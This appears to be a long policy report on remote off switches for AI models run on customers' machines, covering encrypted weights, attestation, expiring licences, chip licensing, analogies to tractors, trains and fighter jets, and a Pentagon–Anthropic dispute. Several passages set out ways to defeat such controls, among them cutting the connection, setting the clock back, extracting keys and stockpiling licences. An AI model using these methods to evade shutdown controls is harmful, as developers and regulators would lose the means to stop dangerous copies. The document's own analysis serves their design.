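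A customer's consent makes the off switch easier to defend. A large insurer has lawyers and can refuse the clause, ask for a lower price or buy from someone else. But businesses often accept standard terms without negotiating them, and Cohere can amend its licence by posting a new version on its website. Agreeing to unspecified "measures" under a contract that can change this way is fairly weak consent to a shutdown. Virginia's requirement for a separate agreement is a sensible answer, and developers could adopt it voluntarily.

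The most obvious reason for an enterprise to refuse a shutdown clause is business continuity. Revlon had other distribution centres, but an insurer that had rebuilt its claims department around one model might have no quick substitute. The insurer could pay to keep a second model ready, or negotiate for a partial shutdown that blocked only the dangerous use.

The switch would also give the developer an advantage in disputes unrelated to safety. Revlon may have been right that the software didn't work, but it was losing millions of dollars in sales a day while the two sides argued. Mistral's terms already list both late payment and the risk of harm as reasons to suspend a customer. A better clause would restrict the remote switch to serious safety problems and legal orders and leave unpaid bills to the courts. The insurer could also ask for an independent expert to review each shutdown soon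 afterwards, with the developer paying for any it couldn't justify.

Attackers might use the switch too. If one set of credentials could disable every installation, someone who stole it could shut off the model at banks, insurers and hospitals at the same time. Giving each customer a separate key and requiring two people to approve every shutdown would reduce this danger. But a remote switch still needs some connection to the outside, and many customers chose to run the model themselves to avoid one.

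A customer determined to keep the model could also cut that connection or try to remove the switch from the software. Customers that left the switch in place would mostly be willing to stop when asked. For them, it might save the hours or days needed to find the right person and get a decision, which could still matter a great deal if the flaw were dangerous.

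## Encrypted weights and licences that expire

If the developer has encrypted the weights and made the model require both a key and a licence that the developer renews every few days, a customer gains little by cutting the connection. The model will stop when the current licence expires.

### How a locked model starts

The underlying technique is confidential computing, in which a processor seals off part of its memory so that not even the machine's administrator can read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, gives a reference design for running models this way. One use it lists is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the model with the customer.

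Suppose a developer installs a model at an insurer. Under this design, the model would start as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a separate system that stores keys and decides who may use them. The insurer gets a file that it can store and back up but can't read.
2. The insurer's machine starts a small program, the loader, in protected memory. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
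3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loader's code and signs a report containing it. This report is the attestation. It also includes a new public key, which lets others encrypt messages that only the loader can read.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved. If so, it encrypts the weights' key for the loader and sends it over.
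5. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering questions.

This arrangement lets the insurer run the model without being able to read its weights. With ordinary encryption, the insurer would have to decrypt the file into normal memory to use it, and its engineers could copy the weights from there.

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so these chips need the protection too, and Nvidia has built it into its recent ones. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU supplies its own attestation report and releases the keys for a session only after all the checks pass. The weights stay protected in the GPU's memory and on the link from the main processor.

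The fingerprint makes the developer's controls hard to remove. If the insurer edited the loader to save the decrypted weights to disk, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not send the key. The same check can also benefit the insurer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the loader's source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. The insurer could then see exactly what would make the model stop, which is better than agreeing to unspecified "measures" in a contract.

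Where the key service runs affects who can stop the model. Running it in the developer's account at the cloud company that hosts the model is most convenient, but anyone who took over that account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. If the developer runs the service on its own machine, it has sole control, but it must build a secure service and connect it to the insurer's building. The key service can also run inside the protected memory, so that the key never leaves it. This gives the best protection against theft, and a RAND report on securing weights effectively requires it at the two highest security levels. But the developer then doesn't hold the key, so it would need some other way to stop the model.

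Confidential computing also slows models down. In tests on a single Nvidia H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that output fell by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A customer would need about 27% more chips to make up for the larger loss. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports much smaller slowdowns of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The type of model may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each piece of text, so encrypting data on its way to the chip may take a larger share of the total time.

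### Withholding the key

The developer can stop the insurer's copy by setting the key service to refuse its next request, which leaves the file on the insurer's disk unreadable. But a copy that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need the key again, so it will keep running until the machine restarts, perhaps because of a power cut or a software update. Servers can run for months without restarting, and an insurer that knew it had lost the key would try to keep the machine on.

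Withholding the key is more useful against backups, because every backup of the encrypted file needs the same key. If the developer gave each customer a separate key and then destroyed the insurer's, all the insurer's encrypted copies would become useless, including any its staff had forgotten. This is much stronger than a signed deletion certificate, but it doesn't cover a copy that is still running or one made before the developer encrypted the weights.

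The key service also shows the developer when a copy starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to start the model. If a person had to approve each connection, a copy that stopped for any reason would stay off until the developer agreed to restart it.

To stop a running copy, the developer can make the loader require an expiring licence, a short signed message that permits the model to run until a certain time. The loader regularly requests a new licence. If the old one expires before a new one arrives, the loader stops answering and erases the weights from memory. The insurer can't simply delete this rule, because the key service wouldn't give the key to an altered loader.

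### How long a stop takes

Let L be the length of a licence and r the time between renewals. Each renewal starts a new licence of length L, which replaces the old one. If the developer decides to stop the copy just after a renewal, the copy can run for the full L. If the developer decides just before the next renewal, the copy can run for only L − r. The stop delay is therefore between L − r and L.

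The same reasoning gives the length of outage a customer can survive. The worst time to lose the connection is just before a renewal, when L − r remains on the licence. The customer can therefore count on surviving an outage of up to L − r, and will survive a longer one only if it starts soon enough after a renewal.

Suppose L is 72 hours and the loader renews its licence every day at noon, so r is 24 hours. If the developer decides to stop the copy at 1pm on Monday, the licence issued an hour earlier lasts until noon on Thursday, 71 hours away. If it decides at 11am on Tuesday, the copy still stops at noon on Thursday, but the delay is only 49 hours. The delay is always between 48 and 72 hours, and the insurer can count on the model running through a 48-hour outage.

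The developer can't guarantee a stop that is faster than the longest outage the customer wants to survive, because the loader can't distinguish a broken cable from a refusal to renew. But the developer can renew more often. With a 49-hour licence and hourly renewals, the insurer can still survive a 48-hour outage, and the longest stop delay falls from 72 hours to 49. This seems clearly better if the connection is reliable. The developer can also send a command to stop at once, which would work if the customer cooperates. If the customer blocks the command or can't receive it, the model stops when the licence expires.

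Air-gapped systems are harder, because someone has to carry each new licence in by hand. Suppose a licence lasts a year and a technician renews it on the last day. Then r equals L, so the stop delay can range from zero to a year, and the model stops if the technician is a day late. Renewing 30 days early gives the customer a month of slack, but the delay is then between 30 and 365 days. If the developer is equally likely to discover a problem on any day, the average delay is about six and a half months.

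| Licence length (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Stop delay | Outage the customer can count on surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 to 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 49 hours | 1 hour | 48 to 49 hours | 48 hours |
| 365 days, by hand | 365 days | 0 to 365 days | None |
| 365 days, by hand | 335 days | 30 to 365 days | 30 days |
| 45 days, by hand | 30 days | 15 to 45 days | 15 days |

These figures assume that the customer can't extract the key or the decrypted weights. With either, it could run the model on ordinary machines without a licence. Protected processors have known weaknesses, especially when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, so a developer shouldn't rely on them completely.

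Expiring licences also work only if the customer can't set the clock back. The owner of a computer can normally change its clock, which would keep a licence from expiring. The loader therefore needs a source of time that the customer doesn't control. The developer can send a signed time to a connected machine, but an air-gapped one would need its own tamper-resistant clock or counter.

Finally, the customer must not be able to save licences for later or use one twice. A customer with three spare 72-hour licences could run the model for nine more days.

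### Who is building these systems

The technique is older than today's large models. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces it back through MLCapsule, a 2021 research system that ran a provider's model on the user's device while keeping the weights hidden. Nvidia's protected GPUs have since made it practical for much larger models.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell protected computing, and Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production systems that use it to run language models, according to *OTRO* (2026). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's system, which has a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model and its software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a roughly 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both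 launch such services by mid-2027.

Cohere already offers one, called Model Vault Encrypted. It uses protected processors and an attestation service from Intel, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the goal is to prevent every company involved, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and responses. Cohere operates Model Vault Encrypted itself, so it presumably doesn't need an expiring licence to stop the service.

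The closest match to the insurer's installation comes from Red Hat, which sells software for companies' own data centres. Its *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes putting a proprietary model in an encrypted container that stays inert until it reaches an attested processor. The main parts of a developer's switch therefore exist. But most companies promote them as a way to protect customers' data or the developer's trade secrets, and there is little public evidence that developers use them to stop a customer's copy. Some customers, including governments, may also refuse a model that a foreign company can let expire.

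### Licensing the chip instead of the model

A licence could also apply to the chip rather than the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes keys that unlock a fixed amount of computing. Once a chip has done that much work, it slows or shuts down until its operator gets another licence. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need a connection.

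*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that chip makers could deliver by updating the chip's built-in software. A regulator would sign licences, each allowing one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The chip would check the signature, confirm that it hadn't used the licence before, count down the cycles as it worked, and halt when none were left.

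Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. Because the chip counts cycles instead of hours, the owner can't extend the licence by setting a clock back. But the licence would last almost 12 days if the chip ran only half the time, so a regulator couldn't say exactly when the chip would stop.

Air-gapped chips could use the same scheme. Their owner would email the chips' identification numbers to the regulator, or enter them on a website, and then carry the new licences to the chips. The same method would work for a model licence, so an air-gapped customer could renew every few weeks without a visit from the developer.

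However, the chip needs a permanent record of the licences it has used, and Petrie estimates that its spare secure memory might hold only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip had room for 100 licences over a five-year life, each would need to last about 18 days, which limits how quickly a regulator could stop the chip. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip make a fresh request each time, so that an old licence wouldn't work again. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could also demand signed proof that the chip had used its earlier ones, to discourage stockpiling.

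Petrie thought a robust version might take six months to develop, and that public documents suggested the H100 already had the most important security features. Chip licensing remains a proposal, and it wouldn't let AI developers shut off their models themselves. Petrie leaves open which regulator would approve licences, but argues that chip makers shouldn't, because they might worry about bad publicity if they refused a customer. Refusing a licence would also stop everything on the chip, including other developers' models. But chip licensing could stop a model whose weights had leaked without encryption, as long as the thief ran it on chips that required a licence.

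### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, opposes building kill switches into them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a hardwired switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

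This argument is strong against a hidden command that could turn off any chip in the world, but weaker against expiring licences. A hacker who stole the regulator's signing key could create unauthorised licences, but couldn't use the key to turn off anyone's chips. To do that, the hacker would have to stop the regulator from issuing licences until the old ones ran out, which would give people time to respond. The parking-brake objection still applies, because a government could refuse licences for political reasons.

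Nvidia's objection is weaker against a licence for a single model. Nvidia accepts optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and an insurer that had read the loader's code and agreed to the licence would meet both conditions. The developer's key service could still be a single point of failure. If it went down for more than 48 hours, customers with the 72-hour licences described above would start to lose their models, even though nobody had decided to stop them.

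US lawmakers have considered similar controls on exported chips. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer, planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exported AI chips to verify their location, but would only have told officials to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Critics warned in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that this study could lead to a kill switch, which might endanger lives if the chips were in hospitals or critical infrastructure.

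A later version seems to address that concern. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), filed in June, exempts chips in the United States and adds that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause doesn't prohibit a chip maker from adding one voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore goes too far when it claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms.

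The chip industry opposes even location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). But Foster, who now cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

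The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. Supporters now want to include it in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee chair signalled support for chip export measures that committee members want in that bill. The June version of the Chip Security Act would help officials find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't require a way to turn them off.

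## Remote disablement of tractors, chip machines, aircraft and e-books

US lawmakers have held back from requiring an off switch in AI chips, but makers can already disable some other products remotely, including tractors, e-books, trains, chip-making machines and fighter jets. Some makers have a switch, while others can disable the product more slowly by withholding parts and updates.

### Stolen harvesters in Chechnya

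Russian troops who occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022 emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership there. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the troops took 27 machines over several weeks and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely. GPS on the machines showed that they had reached the village of Zakhan Yurt.

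The lock command must have travelled over a wireless connection, but it is unclear who sent it. The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) notes that the reports didn't identify the sender, and that John Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. The whole story also depends on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, as DW noted when repeating CNN's account.

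It is also not known how quickly the lock worked, but speed hardly mattered because the thieves had to move the harvesters hundreds of miles before they could use them. The contact told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could make some money by selling the machines for parts.

The lock caused little controversy because it worked against thieves, and the rightful owner presumably wanted it. A developer trying to disable a stolen model would be in a similar position. Disabling a customer's model would be harder to justify, as Amazon found when it deleted e-books from customers' Kindles in 2009.

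### Orwell's novels disappear from Kindles

In July 2009, after the rights holder complained, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had paid for them. It also removed the books from its store and refunded the customers. Italie (2009) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*, that a third party had put the books in the store without owning the rights.

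Amazon removed copies of *1984* from Kindles over Whispernet, the Kindle's wireless network, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon secretly removes 1984 from the Kindle*. The removal took one night, according to the digital-rights group EFF. A Kindle with its wireless connection turned off would presumably have kept its copy until the owner turned the connection back on.

Customers had to rely on Amazon to undo the deletion. In September, it offered to replace the books for free and restore any notes customers had made in them (Helft, 2009, *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book*). Customers who no longer wanted the books could have a gift certificate or a cheque instead.

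Many customers were less upset about losing a cheap book than about learning that Amazon could take it. One who had paid 99 cents for *1984* told reporters he had never imagined that Amazon could delete something he had bought (CBC News, 2009). Jay Edelson, a lawyer planning a class action, said a shop that had sent someone the wrong book couldn't climb through their window to take it back. In *Amazon Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Kindle Deletion*, Geist (2009) identified the plaintiff in one such suit as a 17-year-old who had bought *1984* for his summer homework.

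Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised. The company also promised to change its systems so that it would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances", according to ABA Journal's *'Big Brother' Amazon Deleted Orwell E-Books, Some Say; Lawyer Threatens Suit*. Amazon didn't rule out deleting books in other circumstances or say that it would give up the technical ability to do so.

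### Polish trains that locked themselves

A product can also contain a switch that disables it without any connection to its maker. In spring 2022, an independent Polish workshop called SPS finished overhauling a train for Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. The train's computer showed it was ready to run, but it wouldn't move. A second train soon failed in the same way. SPS had underbid the manufacturer, Newag, by about $750,000 for the contract to overhaul 11 of these trains. The railway eventually charged SPS penalties of 2 million zloty, or about €462,000, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

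SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team of hackers, who found code that disabled trains under certain conditions. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) lists several of these conditions. One lock took effect if a train spent at least 10 days within the GPS coordinates of a competitor's workshop, another if someone replaced a particular component, and a third after a million kilometres. The trains checked these conditions themselves. One train also had a modem that received information about the locks, but removing it didn't stop anything from working.

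Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told reporters that an early version of the lock disabled any train that had stood still for long enough, including trains that a railway had simply parked. The team thinks someone then added the workshop coordinates to avoid this. Notes from Poland puts the time before locking at 10 days, while 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* puts it at 21.

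Another lock had a programming error. A train due for maintenance in November 2021 contained code that reported a false compressor failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", but the code checked each number separately, so the condition was true only from the 21st onwards in November and December. The train was already in the workshop on 21 November 2021 and returned to service in January, when the condition was false. It ran normally until 21 November 2022, when it stopped, a year late. An expiring licence for a model would need careful testing, because a similar mistake could leave a dangerous copy running or stop a harmless one.

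In their talk *We've not been trained for this*, Redford, q3k and MrTick of the Dragon Sector team said that railways paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company 10 minutes. The hackers needed about two months to get their first train moving. They also found that a sequence of button presses in the cab would release one of the locks, but a software update removed this option after the media reported their success.

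The hackers mostly unlocked trains by changing stored settings. They didn't change the software, because a railway would have had to get it recertified before using the train. According to Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, they therefore couldn't fix the train with the faulty date check. They put their method into a tool that also worked on trains at other railways. They examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

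In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025), Newag denies ever adding anything meant to make trains fail or to prevent competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business, and blames SPS for hacking the trains instead of buying a software licence. Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. However, Woźniak found that Newag states in its own lawsuit that the hackers installed no modified software, which makes it hard to blame them for the locks. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the hackers' findings trustworthy.

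In that lawsuit, which opened in Warsaw in August 2024, Newag accuses SPS and the hackers of infringing its copyright and demands almost 6 million zloty. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. The dispute depends partly on *Top System*, an earlier decision by the EU's highest court. The ruling allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it (convert it back into readable code) to correct errors, and even to disable a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the hackers corrected no errors, because they only changed a setting. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which setting to change without studying the code.

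A European customer that found an undisclosed switch in a model's software might rely on the same ruling to remove it. The customer would have a weaker case for removing a switch it had agreed to, because that switch would be hard to call an error.

The hackers counted six official Polish investigations by the end of 2024, two of them criminal. In *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau announced an audit of a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains to look for technical features that limited competition in servicing.

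The scandal seems to have done little lasting damage to Newag's sales, perhaps because customers still needed its trains even if they distrusted the company. Its shares fell as much as 17% on the morning the story broke in December 2023, but closed only about 6% down. Newag's *List prezesa* (2026), the chief executive's annual letter, reports record revenue of 2.39 billion zloty for 2025, up 50% in a year.

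### Chip machines and their spare parts

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest parts of a chip. ASML is their only manufacturer, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC is its biggest customer for them. The sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government about its ability to disable the machines. ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

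A longer version of the story, Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, describes the shut-off as part of ASML's regular servicing and updates. The article doesn't state how long a shut-off would take, and there is no report that ASML has used one at TSMC. An invader could presumably prevent a shut-off by disconnecting the machines soon enough.

But disconnecting the machines wouldn't keep them running for long because, according to the same sources, they need such frequent maintenance that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's engineers do some routine maintenance, so an invader who forced them to cooperate might gain some time, but would still run out of parts because no other manufacturer could supply them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory unable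 to operate.

### The F-35 and its American data

Twenty countries have signed up to use the F-35, an American fighter jet. In March 2025, after the US halted military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, rumours spread that the US could remotely disable its allies' F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied, "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin, *There Is No Kill Switch*). The Belgian and Swiss militaries also denied that outsiders could block the aircraft.

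There is no public evidence that the F-35 has a kill switch. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the US doesn't need one, because exported jets would become unusable without American support. Sealed electronic components have to go back to designated facilities for repair. An allied air force could keep some jets flying with its existing spares and parts from grounded aircraft, but those would eventually run out.

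If an ally lost American support, its F-35s would become less effective even before they stopped flying. Before each mission, crews load data about enemy radars and air defences, which the jet uses to identify threats and choose a route where it is least likely to be detected. This data passes through an American-controlled logistics network and depends on work at facilities in the US. Allies pay for it, but US policy doesn't let them test it independently outside the continental US. Without access to new data, their jets could still fly with old data, but at greater risk of being shot down.

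This kind of control works slowly, and TWZ doesn't estimate how long a cut-off fleet would last. The closest precedent is Turkey, which the US expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019 after it bought a Russian air-defence system. The US also withheld jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for. The case shows that Washington is willing to cut off an ally, but not how quickly a working fleet would decline.

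Israel negotiated an exception that lets it operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets' data, but the US refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimates that Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35. A buyer that wants independence therefore has to negotiate it early or face a long and expensive replacement later.

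Despite the denials, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two US allies were publicly re-evaluating their plans for new fighters. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* reported that Canada, which had ordered 88 F-35s, faced calls to reconsider. Those worries were reasonable even though the rumour seems to have been false, because a government that depends on American parts and data can lose the use of its jets even without a kill switch.

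### Which kind of control a model has

A switch stops a product when someone chooses or when a preset condition is met. Dependence on things that only the maker supplies works more slowly.

| Product | What can stop it | Does the maker need a connection? | Has anyone used it? | How fast it works | Can the holder restore the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines | Remote lock | Yes | Yes, according to one source | Unknown | The thieves were looking for a way |
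| Orwell's books on Kindles | Remote deletion | Yes | Yes | Overnight | Only with Amazon's help |
| Newag trains | Locks in the train's own computer | No | Yes, according to the hackers; Newag denies building them | At once, when the conditions are met | Yes, after about two months' work |
| ASML's machines | Remote shut-off, or lack of parts | Only for the shut-off | Not at TSMC, as far as is known | Unknown for the shut-off; quickly without parts | Probably not without ASML |
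| F-35 | Lack of parts, software and data | No | Only to withhold deliveries from Turkey | Gradually | Partly, if it has negotiated Israel's kind of independence |

A holder may be able to defeat a kill switch by cutting the connection or changing the software, but this does little to reduce its dependence on the maker for parts and updates, and disconnecting also cuts off the updates. The maker needs no hidden code to exploit that dependence, since it only has to stop supplying them. But withholding supplies may be too slow for an emergency, and it gives the holder time to stockpile parts or find another supplier.

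A customer that uses a model through the developer's service depends completely on the developer. But a copy on the customer's own machines has no remote off switch unless the developer built one in, and it needs almost nothing from the developer to keep working. The same weights and software will work as well in ten years as they do today. The chips will eventually fail, but the customer can buy new ones from an unrelated company.

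An expiring licence makes the customer of such a model depend on the developer for renewals, much as TSMC depends on ASML for parts. The developer chooses how long each licence lasts, whereas ASML can't easily choose how fast its machines wear out. But the need for a licence is artificial, and a skilled attacker might defeat the software and encryption that enforce it, whereas TSMC's need for parts is physical.

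A frozen model falls behind in the sense that it lacks information about events after its training, and competitors gradually get better models. An F-35 flying with old data has a similar problem, but the holder of a model can do more about it. The holder can give the model recent documents or fine-tune it on new material without the developer's help.

A business may still replace its copy once the model is outdated, since few companies want to use a worse model than their rivals. But this could take years, and becoming outdated does little to make a dangerous model safe. A model that can help someone make a chemical weapon will still be able to do so after newer models overtake it. It might become less useful for cyberattacks as companies fix the software flaws it can exploit, but many systems go unpatched for a long time.

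### A tractor cannot be copied

The comparison with physical products fails most clearly when someone can copy a model before the developer stops it. The thieves in Melitopol had 27 machines, and locking a harvester left them with one fewer to use. If they had stolen a model without effective encryption, they could have made a thousand copies before reaching Chechnya, and disabling one would have left 999 running. The developer also would have had no GPS signal to locate the copies.

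Kindle e-books are a closer match for AI models, because both are files. Amazon could delete a book because it controlled the Kindle's software and the network that reached the device, and copy protection made it harder for customers to move the book elsewhere. A developer has no such control over a server that belongs to a customer or a thief.

Copying also makes a successful bypass much more damaging. Dragon Sector's tool had to unlock each train separately, and it was useful only to someone who already had the train. But a customer that extracted a model's decrypted weights could give working copies to anyone. The developer's switch might still work for every other customer, but it would no longer keep the model from people who shouldn't have it.

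Because AI models can be copied, a mistaken shutdown is easier to reverse. A developer that accidentally deleted a customer's model could send an identical one, as Amazon did with Orwell's books. It could not restore the customer's lost working time or any fine-tuned version that existed only on the customer's machines.

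## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2026, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. Anthropic sued, and the court documents describe in unusual detail what a developer can do to a model copy on a classified network. They show that Anthropic couldn't stop such a copy. A federal appeals court still upheld a Pentagon ban on Claude, partly because Anthropic decides how each new model behaves before delivering it.

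### How Claude reached the military

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The model then runs on a partner's platform, much as Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock.

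Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection against misuse. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Some of these are weaker in Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for military work is also looser. It allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which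 an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

At first, the Pentagon seemed comfortable with these terms. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The "any lawful use" demand

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

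Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully wouldn't rule out that surveillance.

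The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, made this a general policy on 9 January 2026 by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5pm on Friday 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might tamper with government technology. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as essential, which contradicted the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to use.

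Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

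### Two designations and two lawsuits

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces lets him exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers government information technology more broadly. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors before Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California.

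On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors. The two sides had still been negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days before that email, Michael had written a memo that called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security.

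Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). But *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors could still use Claude, but not in their Pentagon work.

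### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of back doors and of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

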